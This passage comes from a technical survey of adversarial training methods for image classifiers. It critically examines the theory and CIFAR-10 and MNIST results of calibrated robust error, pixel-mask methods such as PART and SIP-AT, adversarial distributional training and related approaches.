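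One of the tested models had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the digits that people had changed by hand, the model agreed with the human labellers only 12% of the time, because it kept giving its original answer.

The problem is less clear on CIFAR-10. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat changes of up to 8 as too faint to alter the true class. At 16, some images look partly like another class, and at 32, many have changed completely. Low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. Balaji and colleagues disagree about the budget of 8, because the ball around their bird image already contains images of deer at that size. Both groups rely on sample pictures, so it is hard to say how common such images are.

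Large budgets harm clean accuracy. Raising the budget of standard adversarial training from 8 to 16 lowered it by about 16 points in experiments by Ding and colleagues and later in those by Addepalli and colleagues. Wrong labels may be one reason, but a larger budget also makes the task harder even when every label is right.

### Calibrated robust error

Huang and colleagues first split the usual training loss into two parts, one for perturbed images that keep their true class and one for those that don't. The second part acts like label noise. To remove it, they redefine what counts as an error.

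Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and the sign of the score f(x) is the model's answer. Ordinary robust error is the share of images x, with label y, whose ball contains some x′ with

f(x′) · y ≤ 0

Calibrated robust error replaces the original label with the oracle's answer o(x′) for the perturbed image:

f(x′) · o(x′) ≤ 0

Suppose an "image" is a single number, 0.5, and the true class is +1 above zero and −1 below it. With ε = 1, the perturbation ball runs from −0.5 to 1.5. A model that is right everywhere changes its prediction at zero, so it predicts −1 at −0.2. Ordinary robust error counts this as a failure even though −1 is the correct class there. Calibrated robust error is better in this respect because it accepts the correct prediction.

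The theorems that Huang and colleagues prove about it are less convincing. Theorem 1 states that ordinary robust error is never larger than calibrated robust error, so reducing the calibrated error also limits the ordinary one. The example above contradicts this, because the perfect model has a calibrated error of zero but an ordinary error above zero. Huang and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that the model and the oracle are not exactly the same. This isn't enough, because the model could differ from the oracle only at points outside every image's ball, and the contradiction would remain. Their proof needs the stronger assumption that the two decision boundaries never coincide inside a ball.

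Theorem 2 gives an upper bound on calibrated robust error:

R_cali(f) − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R_φ* ) + E[ max φ( f(x′) · y ) ]

where the maximum covers only those x′ in the ball that still have the true label y. Here R* is the lowest possible error on unchanged images, φ is a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, R_φ(f) is its average on unchanged images, and R_φ* is the lowest possible value of that average. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess loss into excess error.

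The proof starts with the loss φ( f(x′) · o(x′) ) over the whole ball. Near the end it sets o(x′) equal to y, which drops every point where the true class has changed. A maximum over fewer points can be smaller, so the result need not be an upper bound. Suppose a model confidently answers +1 throughout the ball from −0.5 to 1.5. It is wrong at −0.2, where the true class is −1, so calibrated robust error counts the image as a failure. The right-hand side omits −0.2 and can be arbitrarily close to zero if the model is confident enough elsewhere. The bound therefore leaves out the mistakes that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

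The training objective that Huang and colleagues derive from the bound is still sensible. It adds the loss on the unchanged image to the highest loss among perturbed images that keep their true class. This is the TRADES objective with an extra condition on the search. If no image in the ball has changed class, the two objectives are the same. Otherwise, TRADES pushes the model's boundary out to the edge of the ball, while the new objective should push it only as far as the true boundary.

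### The mask network

Nobody can run this search directly, because it requires the oracle's answer at every point. Huang and colleagues use a second neural network to approximate it. For each batch, the method does the following:

1. Run PGD in the full ball to get a change δ for each image. A variant replaces the cross-entropy loss with the Carlini–Wagner loss.
2. Give the image and δ to the mask network, which returns a mask M with a factor between 0 and 1 for every colour value.
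3. Multiply the change by the mask, entry by entry, to get the calibrated example x_cal = x + M ⊙ δ.
4. Update the classifier, then the mask network.

For example, if PGD changes three values by (8, −8, 8) and the mask is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the calibrated change is (7.2, −4, 0.8). The calibrated change always stays inside the original ball. On CIFAR-10, the mask network is a ResNet-18 with a new output layer, so it is about as large as the smaller classifier it helps to train.

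The classifier minimises

(1 − p_y(x)) · L(x, y) + β · KL( P(x_cal) ‖ P(x) )

where P(x) is the list of class probabilities and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. The factor in front of L reduces the weight of images that the model already classifies confidently. The second term teaches the model to give similar answers for the calibrated example and the original, with β = 5 by default.

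The mask network has its own two-part loss:

KL( P(x_cal) ‖ P(x + δ) ) + β₁ · L(x_cal, y)

The first part keeps the model's output close to its output under the full attack, which pushes the mask towards 1. The second part is low when the model classifies the calibrated example correctly, which pushes towards a weaker change. Raising β₁ shifts the balance towards weaker changes. Huang and colleagues mostly used β₁ values between 0.05 and 0.3.

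### The model as its own labeller

The second part of the mask loss is supposed to ensure that the oracle still gives the original label. But L is the loss of the model being trained, so this part uses that model in place of the oracle.

The mask network can go wrong in two ways. If an attack fools the model on a picture that is still obviously a bird, the loss is high and the mask network learns to weaken the change, even though such pictures are the most useful for adversarial training. If the change has turned the bird into a deer and the model still classifies it as a bird, the loss is low, so the mask network leaves the change in place and the model trains on the wrong label.

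Addepalli and colleagues provide some support for using the model this way. They also treat the model's prediction as a stand-in for the oracle's, because when they attack a robust model with a large budget, the resulting images tend to look like the class the model now predicts. Their method therefore trains the model on a mixture of two targets, its output on the unchanged image and its output on a strongly perturbed one.

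In an ablation on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Addepalli and colleagues removed the model's prediction for the strongly perturbed image from the training target. Clean accuracy fell from 80.24% to 79.29%, and accuracy under a strong gradient-based attack fell from 51.40% to 50.60% at ε = 8 but rose from 22.73% to 23.65% at ε = 16. Including the prediction therefore helped slightly at the standard budget of ε = 8. However, Addepalli and colleagues only begin to use these predictions in the last quarter of training, once the model is fairly robust, whereas Huang and colleagues use them from the first batch, when they are still guesses.

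Huang's paper shows masks for a few MNIST digits attacked at ε = 0.4. The factors are low on the digit and high on the background, so the mask mostly protects the strokes. This would help against a change that erases part of an 8 to make a 3, but it would do little against one that draws a new stroke on the background.

The MNIST scores are also inconclusive. Huang's model trained at ε = 0.4 kept 95.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 92.3% for standard adversarial training at 0.3. (Standard training at 0.4 failed altogether.) But if people see a different digit somewhere in the ball for 21% of images, a model that always matched their labels could have a true robust accuracy of at most about 79%. A much higher score means that the attack missed those points or that the model's prediction stays the same when people see a different digit.

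No simple rule can completely replace the oracle, as Tramèr and colleagues prove for distance measures. If a measure placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. A mask that removed exactly the changes that alter the true class would need the same knowledge.

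### Are the examples more diverse?

Huang and colleagues argue in appendix F that pixel-level adaptation could give more diverse adversarial examples, but they did not measure this. Their argument is based on a drawing of an image, a decision boundary and a ball of radius ε that crosses the boundary. A per-image method shrinks the ball until it just touches the boundary, and finds the point of contact. Pixel-level adaptation can instead find other points on the boundary inside the original ball.

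A linear classifier with two pixel values makes the drawing precise. Let the changes to the two values be δ₁ and δ₂, and let the score of the correct class minus that of the wrong class be

3δ₁ + δ₂ + 2

The model is right while this is positive, so the boundary is the line 3δ₁ + δ₂ = −2. The smallest ℓ∞ ball that reaches it has radius 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.5 and touches it only at (−0.5, −0.5). With ε = 1, the ball contains a segment of the boundary 2.11 long, from (−1, 1) to (−1/3, −1).

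The masked change can reach only half of this segment, from (−1/3, −1) to (−2/3, 0). Both weights are positive, so PGD lowers both pixels as far as it can and ends at a change of (−1, −1). The mask multiplies each pixel's change by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can't produce the points on the other half, which require raising the second pixel.

The table compares the boundary points available to each method. The last column gives the average distance between two random points on the segment, which is a third of the segment's length.

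| Allowed changes | Boundary points within reach | Length | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) only | 0 | 0 |
| Ball of radius 0.6 | (−0.47, −0.6) to (−0.6, −0.2) | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Mask on the PGD change (−1, −1) | (−1/3, −1) to (−2/3, 0) | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Ball of radius 1 | (−1/3, −1) to (−1, 1) | 2.11 | 0.70 |

As the drawing shows, a mask allows more possible examples than shrinking a single budget to the boundary. But the mask network always gives the same mask for the same image and starting change δ, so each starting change leads to only one example. For a linear classifier, PGD ends in the same corner from every random start, so restarts would add no new examples.

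The mask network's loss doesn't favour variety either. In the linear example, it depends only on the score, which is the same at every point on a line parallel to the boundary. We can treat the score as the log-odds of the correct class, which PGD lowers to −2. The mask loss is lowest at a score of about −1.47 when β₁ = 0.1 and about −0.94 when β₁ = 0.3. The minimum reaches the boundary, where the score is zero, only when β₁ = 1. At the usual settings, then, the calibrated example is still well beyond the boundary. With β₁ = 0.1, multiplying both changes by 0.87 gives the lowest possible loss, so a single factor for the whole image does as well as any pixel-level mask.

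Real networks are nonlinear, and PGD restarts on them end far apart, with the changes nearly at right angles. Applying two random masks, with factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, to the same full-strength change would give results only about 41° apart. So any large differences between calibrated examples for the same image would probably come from the PGD restarts.

The comparison with per-image budgets also depends on their size. In the drawing, the ball shrinks until it touches the boundary. At radius 0.6 it contains a short piece of the boundary, and at radius 1 it contains more of the boundary than the mask can reach. Balaji and colleagues' budgets often grow well beyond the usual ε, so a per-image ball can contain boundary points that no mask within the shared ball could reach, though whether a method finds them depends on its search.

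Even the smallest ball that reaches the boundary can touch it in several places. If the second pixel has no effect on the score, the boundary is 3δ₁ = −2, and the smallest ball touches it along an entire side, which is 1.33 long. A curved boundary could touch the ball of radius 0.5 at two opposite corners, such as (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). These points are 1.41 apart, farther than any two masked examples in the table. So the claim holds when the boundary is straight, both pixels affect the score, and the ball is as small as possible, but the two kinds of method don't differ this way in general.

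### Results and the mask ablation

Huang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. All the attacks used a budget of 8 or very close to it.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.0% | 51.9% | 50.9% |
| TRADES | 82.8% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| Friendly Adversarial Training | 85.1% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Calibrated, PGD, β₁ = 0.05 | 84.1% | 54.9% | 50.8% |
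| Calibrated, Carlini–Wagner, β₁ = 0.05 | 84.2% | 54.5% | 51.3% |
| Calibrated, PGD, β₁ = 0.3 | 88.0% | 49.9% | 47.8% |

With β₁ = 0.05, the PGD version gained three points over standard adversarial training under 100-step PGD, but nothing under the Carlini–Wagner loss. Changing the attack's loss shifted the standard model's result by one point and the calibrated model's by 4.1, so the cross-entropy gradient is evidently a worse guide to the calibrated model's weaknesses. Customized Adversarial Training had an even larger gap between the two losses.

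Huang and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain their results. Their model's accuracy under Square Attack, which does not use gradients, was 56.4%, compared with 55.12% for standard adversarial training. They write that this attack reduced accuracy more than the gradient-based ones did, but their tables show the opposite, as one would expect without masking. However, Square Attack missed many of the weaknesses that targeted attacks revealed in the MMA model. Huang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks, so their model's robustness could be lower than any of these figures.

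The results are better for a larger network. On a WideResNet, the Carlini–Wagner version with β₁ = 0.05 raised accuracy from 55.8% to 58.7% under PGD and from 54.2% to 56.0% under the Carlini–Wagner loss, with almost the same clean accuracy. That version also trains on the Carlini–Wagner loss. The PGD version had 53.9% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss, slightly less than standard training. On CIFAR-100, both versions raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by more than three points but changed its accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss by less than half a point.

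In an ablation that removed the mask and trained on the full PGD change, clean accuracy clearly fell, as did the sum of clean and robust accuracy. The mask therefore helps, but removing it both takes away the uneven pattern across pixels and makes the perturbation larger overall. Training a model with one shrink factor per image, equal to the average of that image's mask, would separate the two effects.

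In another of Huang's experiments, lowering β from 5 to 1, which gives the adversarial term less weight, raised clean accuracy from 84.1% to 86.8% and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.6% to 51.1%. Raising β₁ from 0.05 to 0.3, which weakens the adversarial examples, led to the same 51.1% but with 88.0% clean accuracy. Weakening the examples therefore worked better than giving them less weight, but this doesn't show that the weakening must differ between pixels. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports small gains in both clean and robust accuracy just from giving the least confident images a smaller budget.

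The mask also allowed training at larger budgets. As Huang and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 12, accuracy under PGD kept rising, and the sum of clean and robust accuracy fell more slowly than with TRADES or standard adversarial training. These results fit the idea that the mask weakens the most harmful changes, but again the average size of the change may explain them.

None of these experiments isolates diversity, because Huang and colleagues did not compare several calibrated examples for the same image or vary the examples' diversity while keeping their strength fixed.

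### Pixel-reweighted adversarial training

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, set the pixel budgets by a fixed rule instead of a learned mask. Their method, PART, keeps the full budget of 8 for pixels that matter most to the model's answer and lowers it to 7 for the rest. (They describe PART as the first pixel-based method of its kind, though Huang's appeared three years earlier.)

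They started with a simple experiment that does hold the total budget fixed. They divided each CIFAR-10 image into quarters and trained with a budget of 6 in one quarter and 12 in the other three. Moving the small budget from the bottom right to the upper left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.75% to 47.69%. Repeated runs of their other CIFAR-10 models usually differ by less than 0.3 points, so the effect is probably real. The experiment shows that the location of the change can matter, but not why a small budget works better in the upper left.

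PART finds the important pixels by class activation mapping, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to show which regions of an image contribute most to a given class. It trains with a uniform budget for the first 20 of 80 epochs, because an untrained model can't identify important regions reliably. Huang's method lacks this sensible precaution. After that, PART applies the lower budget at every PGD step. Later steps then start from a different point than they would in plain PGD, so PART can change a pixel in the opposite direction from plain PGD.

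Each arrow in the table goes from the base method to the same method with PART. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images separately. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and base method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 82.58% → 83.42% | 41.63% → 41.74% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 78.16% → 79.36% | 45.05% → 45.97% |
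| CIFAR-10, MART | 76.82% → 78.67% | 45.10% → 45.19% |
| SVHN, standard | 91.06% → 93.14% | 45.48% → 45.67% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 43.51% → 44.87% | 10.53% → 10.76% |

Clean accuracy rose by one or two points in most cases, and robustness hardly changed except with TRADES. These gains are modest but consistent, and evaluation with AutoAttack makes them more trustworthy than Huang's. However, PART also reduces the total perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the smaller budget further, to 4, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell slightly, much as one would expect from a smaller budget for every pixel. To show that the choice of pixels matters, they would need to compare PART with a uniform budget between 7 and 8.

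They also offer a theoretical analysis of two pixels with a linear model and a squared loss, (y − f(x))². It is meant to show how pixels of unequal importance change the best attack. In the case they concentrate on, the first change is at its limit ε₁ and the second is

δ₂ = ( y − f(x) − ω₁ε₁ ) / ω₂

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the weights of the pixels. Substituting these changes into the model gives an output of exactly y, so the loss is zero. This is the worst possible attack, not the best one. The conditions that Zhang and colleagues use hold at the lowest point of this loss as well as at the highest. The loss is actually highest in a corner, with both changes at their limits, and unequal weights don't alter that.

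### Protecting the important pixels instead

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, do the opposite of PART. Their method, SIP-AT, allows no change to the important pixels and the full budget everywhere else. They argue that standard adversarial training destroys fragile details that are useful for recognising unchanged images.

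To choose the pixels for CIFAR, they compute the gradient of an already adversarially trained network for each image and protect the smallest set of values that accounts for half of the gradient's total size. The next table compares the methods in their experiments. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8.

| Dataset and network | Standard | PART | SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
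| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.39% / 28.40% | 79.99% / 34.89% | 82.34% / 35.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 83.85% / 45.52% | 78.48% / 33.84% | 86.07% / 36.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 53.98% / 14.76% | 52.88% / 14.48% | 58.97% / 11.79% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 57.39% / 17.23% | 51.84% / 14.78% | 63.93% / 13.00% |

SIP-AT had the highest clean accuracy in all four cases, but it was less robust than standard adversarial training in three of them. The exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the baseline was very weak. It scored 28.40% under AutoAttack, while Zhang and colleagues measured 41.63% for the same kind of model and Addepalli and colleagues measured 48.68%. PART also did much worse here than in its own paper, so the training settings probably matter more than the difference between the two methods.

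SIP-AT was more accurate than standard training at smaller budgets. With SIP-AT, the CIFAR-10 WideResNet had 81.26% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 80.07% for standard training, but its accuracy was slightly lower at ε = 2 and more than three points lower at ε = 4. A model trained with a smaller uniform budget shows a similar pattern.

On photographs of 200 bird species, Redgrave and Czajka also tried protecting the regions that people had outlined as the bird, instead of regions chosen using the model's gradients. With a ResNet-50, the human outlines gave 52.28% clean accuracy and 5.04% under AutoAttack at ε = 8, while the gradient-based masks gave 57.21% and 1.64%. Some of the gradient-based masks included objects near the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder. The feeder helps to predict the species in this dataset but isn't part of the bird, so using the model to choose the regions would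 protect the wrong thing. But the two kinds of mask may also cover different amounts of the image, which would itself affect the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

Huang's masks on MNIST resemble SIP-AT more than PART, since they reduce the change on the digit and leave the background almost unrestricted. Yet all three methods had higher reported clean accuracy than standard adversarial training in their main CIFAR-10 tests. If protecting the object and protecting the background both help, the reason may simply be that every mask weakens the perturbation.

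### Does it matter which pixels change?

The best controls so far come from a study of attacks. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) limit the average change across all the pixels in an image to 4 and the change at any one pixel to about 12, so the attacker has to decide where to use the shared budget. Their method rewards changes at pixels where the gradient on the unchanged image is above average and penalises changes elsewhere.

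On ten robust models, this fooled between 2.5 and 17.7 percentage points more images than the best of three ordinary attacks under the same limits. The most important tenth of the pixels received 19% to 30% of the total change, compared with about 11% for the ordinary attacks. (An attack designed specifically for a shared budget of this kind was stronger still.)

Shirian and Vadaei then replaced the map of important pixels with either a randomly shuffled version or an inverted one. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassified after each version of the attack.

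| Map guiding the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Shuffled | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Gradient-based | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

The gradient-based map performed much better than the others, so the choice of pixels matters for an attack with a shared budget. But between 30% and 43% of the improvement came from the shuffled map, which contains no information about the image, so spreading the change unevenly was useful in itself. The same could be true in adversarial training, where a mask might raise accuracy even if it doesn't target the right pixels. Shuffling each training image's mask would test this, because the average factor would stay the same.

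## Adversarial distributional training: learning a spread of examples for each image

Per-image budgets and pixel masks change the size of a perturbation, and any variety among the examples for one image is a side effect. Adversarial distributional training (ADT) makes that variety part of the training objective. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, learn a probability distribution of perturbations around each training image and train the classifier on examples drawn from it. They also measured how far apart the examples were. (Budgets are in units of 1/255, and distances between perturbations are on the scale from 0 to 1.)

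Dong and colleagues worried that ordinary adversarial training against one attack may leave a model weak against others, and that PGD examples from random restarts may lie close together. For the second point they cite Tashiro and colleagues, who found that random starts differ little in the model's scores. This finding doesn't show how close the finished examples are in their pixels.

### Why the average loss is not enough

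Ordinary adversarial training looks for the single worst perturbation δ in the ball. ADT looks for the worst distribution p, meaning the one whose draws have the highest average loss:

min over θ of E[ max over p of E_{δ∼p}[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ]

On its own, this objective gives no variety at all. An average can never exceed the largest value in it, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the worst point, and ADT turns back into ordinary adversarial training. Dong and colleagues prevent this by adding the entropy H(p) to the quantity that the attack maximises:

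E_{δ∼p}[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ · H(p), where H(p) = −E_{δ∼p}[ log p(δ) ]

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is highest when every point in the ball is equally likely and falls toward negative infinity as the distribution shrinks to a point. The weight λ sets how much loss the attack gives up for more spread.

If p can have any shape, the best distribution has a density proportional to exp(L/λ). Suppose an image has only three possible perturbations, A, B and C, with losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1, and C doesn't fool the model. The table shows the best probabilities for several values of λ.

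| λ | A | B | C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0% | 1.97 |
| 1 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 1.82 |
| 10 | 35% | 35% | 29% | 1.41 |

A small weight brings in B at almost no cost. A large one also brings in C, which is useless as an adversarial example.

### The shape of the distribution

A real image has far too many perturbations to list, so Dong and colleagues restrict p to a family that they can adjust by gradient ascent. They draw each of the 3,072 changes separately:

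δ = ε · tanh(u), where u is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so every draw lies inside the ball. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 8, for example, a draw of u = 0.5 changes the value by 3.7, u = 1 by 6.1 and u = 1.5 by 7.2. Each image has its own 3,072 means and 3,072 standard deviations.

To adjust μ and σ, the search needs to know how the loss would change with them, but a random draw stands in between. The usual solution is to write u = μ + σr, where r is standard Gaussian noise. Once r is drawn, δ depends on μ and σ through an ordinary formula, and the gradient can pass through it. The search averages this gradient over five draws of r and takes seven steps. The entropy has a formula too. Each value contributes

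r²/2 + log σ + log(1 − tanh²(μ + σr)) + constant

on average over r. The log σ term rewards a wide spread, and the last logarithm penalises changes that crowd against the edge of the ball.

Dong and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.01. Their formula sums the entropy of all 3,072 values, which would make 0.01 a very heavy weight. Halving the spread of every value would lower the weighted entropy term by about 21, whereas a classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. The best distribution around a robust model would then be close to uniform noise. But the learned perturbations are about as strong as PGD's, so the software probably averages the entropy over the values instead.

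Drawing each value separately also limits the kind of variety the distribution can have. Suppose an attack works only if two pixel values both rise or both fall. PGD restarts can find both solutions. If a distribution gave each value an even chance of rising or falling, half its draws would fail, so it has to center on one solution and vary the perturbation around it.

### Generators in place of the search

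The direct search starts over for every image in every batch, and an epoch takes nearly five times as long as with PGD training. Dong and colleagues therefore built two versions in which a generator network learns to produce perturbations for any image. The generator receives the original image and the gradients of the loss at that image and at its FGSM example.

The Gaussian generator outputs μ and σ, and the method then draws the perturbation as before. The free-form generator also takes 64 random numbers and outputs a perturbation directly, so new random numbers can give a new perturbation for the same image. It can represent distributions that the tanh-Gaussian can't, but the entropy no longer has a formula. Another network therefore learns to recover the random numbers from the perturbation, and how well it does this gives a lower bound on the entropy, up to a constant. If the perturbation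 didn't depend on the random numbers, no network could recover them and the bound would be low.

Both generator versions use one draw per image, and they train nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

### How far apart the examples are

Dong and colleagues compared draws from the learned distribution with examples from PGD with random restarts, using 100 test images, an ordinarily trained model and the same ball for both methods. The average pairwise ℓ2 distance was 1.95 for the learned distribution and 1.56 for PGD. The table compares these values with three reference distances for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, which follow from the geometry of the ball and ignore the limits on valid pixel values.

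| Pair of perturbations | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| Two uniformly random points in the ball | 1.42 |
| Two PGD examples | 1.56 |
| Two draws from the learned distribution | 1.95 |
| Two random corners of the ball | 2.46 |
| Two opposite corners | 3.48 |

PGD's examples are slightly farther apart than random points, which agrees with what Mądry and colleagues found using many more restarts. The PGD examples are clustered only in comparison with the learned distribution. Dong and colleagues' plots show the PGD examples in tight clumps and the learned ones scattered, but these plots reduce 3,072 dimensions to two and leave out most of the spread.

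The difference is still considerable. If every perturbation used the full budget on every value, two PGD examples would have opposite signs on about 20% of the values and two learned examples on about 31%, compared with 50% for two perturbations with random signs. Some of the gap could also come from differences in the lengths of the perturbations, which Dong and colleagues don't report.

Entropy and distance measure diversity differently. The uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, yet its points are only 1.42 apart on average, closer than PGD's. Raising λ far enough would therefore reduce the average distance. Entropy also rewards variation equally in every pixel value, while variation lowers the loss least in the values the model hardly uses. Much of the extra variety may therefore be in pixels that make little difference to the model. Comparing the model's scores or the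 wrong classes it predicts across draws would help settle this, but the paper reports neither.

The extra distance did not weaken the attack. Against a PGD-trained model, a stronger form of the direct search, with 20 steps and ten draws per step, reduced accuracy to 49.97%, compared with 50.03% for 20-step PGD. Both attacks reduced accuracy to 0% against the ordinary model on which the distances were measured. The distances might differ on a robust model, and the classifier becomes robust during training.

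### Accuracy after training

The main experiments use a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. In the last column of the table, an image counts as robust only if the model withstands all of the main gradient-based attacks on it. These include PGD, an attack using the Carlini–Wagner loss, and a feature attack, which makes the network's internal representation of the image resemble that of an image from another class.

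| Training method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.91% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| ADT, direct search | 86.89% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
| ADT, Gaussian generator | 87.82% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
| ADT, free-form generator | 88.00% | 51.23% | 49.81% |

The direct search raised overall robust accuracy by 2.3 points without lowering clean accuracy. It gained 2.6 points on CIFAR-100, 2.2 on SVHN, and 1.6 on CIFAR-10 when both the baseline and ADT used the TRADES loss. The free-form generator did no better than the Gaussian one, so a more flexible distribution shape apparently didn't help.

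The gain was smaller against a better-tuned baseline. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger WideResNet, early stopping and a better setting for weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 54.20% for PGD training, 55.01% for the direct search, 54.58% for the Gaussian generator and 54.43% for the free-form one. The accuracy of such models has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points across repeated runs, so the generators' gains could be due to chance. Small differences in training settings can shift a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy by much more, about five points.

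Dong and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and there seem to be no later AutoAttack results for their models. Their set of attacks was nearly as strong as AutoAttack on two published models. It reduced accuracy to 44.89% on the network of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 44.04% for AutoAttack, and to 37.40% on the feature-scattering model, compared with 36.62%. The gain from the direct search also appeared under a gradient-free attack, with 56.27% accuracy compared with 54.37% for PGD training.

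The generator versions' lead is more doubtful. Going from one-step FGSM to 100-step PGD lowered accuracy by about nine points for both PGD training and the direct search, but by 11.2 for the Gaussian generator and 13.7 for the free-form one. The generator-trained models gain more against weak attacks than against strong ones, so AutoAttack might reduce their lead further. Their larger drops may be because the generators receive FGSM gradients as input, which may make their perturbations resemble FGSM's.

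### Changing the entropy weight

To test the effect of entropy, Dong and colleagues trained the Gaussian generator version with the entropy weight λ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Raising λ generally increased both the entropy of the learned distributions and the accuracy under attack, but accuracy fell when λ was too high. Without the entropy term, accuracy was about 50%, similar to PGD training, and a suitable λ raised it by more than two percentage points.

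This comes closer to a controlled test of within-image diversity than the experiments on budgets and masks do, because only λ changes while the ball, the networks and the number of examples stay the same.

However, the strength of the examples can change with λ. For a fixed classifier, raising λ either lowers the average loss of the best distribution or leaves it unchanged, as in the table with three perturbations. If the same happened during training, the model became more robust by learning from examples that were weaker on average, which would be good evidence that variety helps. But a generator searches imperfectly. Without the entropy term, it might settle on one predictable kind of perturbation that the classifier quickly learns to resist, much as happened with FGSM training. Entropy would then help by keeping the attack strong. Measuring the average loss of the training examples at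 each λ would distinguish the two explanations.

The fall at high weights is easier to explain, since the distribution moves towards uniform noise and more of its draws fail to fool the model. So variety is at best useful until it weakens the examples too much.

A second comparison also favours a learned spread. L2L, an earlier method, trains a generator that outputs a single perturbation for each image. Using the same classifier and generator design as for ADT, Dong and colleagues measured 47.14% accuracy for L2L under 100-step PGD, about four points below either ADT generator. However, they could not reproduce the results originally reported for L2L, so their version may be weaker than the original.

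### Computation, averaging and a flatter loss

The direct search computes 35 gradients for each image in a batch (seven steps with five draws each), while PGD training computes seven. Dong and colleagues did not train a PGD model with five times as much search, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. It can't explain the whole gain, because the generator versions used less computation than PGD training and still did better than the original baseline.

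Averaging is harder to rule out, because it could make training more stable in two ways even if the draws were close together. The direct search follows the mean gradient of several draws, so it tends to find broad regions of high loss rather than narrow peaks. The classifier then learns to lower the average loss over a region. One could test the role of averaging by giving each image the same noise r every time it appears in training, which would keep the typical strength of the examples but remove most of the variety.

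Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to a flatter loss surface. On 1,000 test images, they measured the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which shows how sharply the loss curves around an image. ADT models had flatter loss surfaces than PGD-trained ones. Varied examples may well help by flattening the loss, but they aren't required for a flat loss, since MMA training also produced one using a single boundary point per image.

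### Adding noise to the search

ATENT also replaces the worst point with a distribution. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, use a density proportional to

exp( L(x′) − (γ/2) · ‖x′ − x‖² )

This is the distribution that an entropy term favours, with a penalty for moving away from the original image x. Sampling from it uses Langevin dynamics, which adds a little Gaussian noise to each gradient step. For ℓ∞ budgets, a projection at the last step replaces the distance penalty.

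In practice, Jagatap and colleagues' CIFAR-10 version is close to ordinary PGD. It takes only ten steps, and the noise added at each step has a standard deviation of at most 0.001, about 3% of the budget. The training loss is a running average over the steps, with 90% of the weight on the last one. The classifier therefore learns mostly from one point per image, and they did not measure how much that point varies.

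ATENT's accuracy under attack is close to that of other methods. Under 20-step PGD, ATENT had 57.23% accuracy, early-stopped PGD training 56.80%, TRADES 56.61% and MART 57.39%. Jagatap and colleagues chose the stopping point at which robust test accuracy peaked, which may account for ATENT's small lead over PGD training. Their model had 59.69% accuracy when they attacked it with ATENT, so ATENT was a weaker attack than PGD.

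### Pushing examples apart

Particle methods create variety by moving several examples at once and making them repel each other. An early one is *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018), which replaces PGD's gradient with

∇L(xᵢ) + (c/M) · Σⱼ [ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · ∇L(xⱼ) + ∇ₓⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ]

M is the number of examples, or particles, and c sets the strength of their interaction. The kernel K is close to 1 for similar particles and close to 0 for distant ones. The first part of the sum shares gradients between nearby particles, and the second part pushes them apart. For two particles at 1 and 2 on a line, with K = exp(−(difference)²/2), the push is −0.61 on the particle at 1 and +0.61 on the particle at 2.

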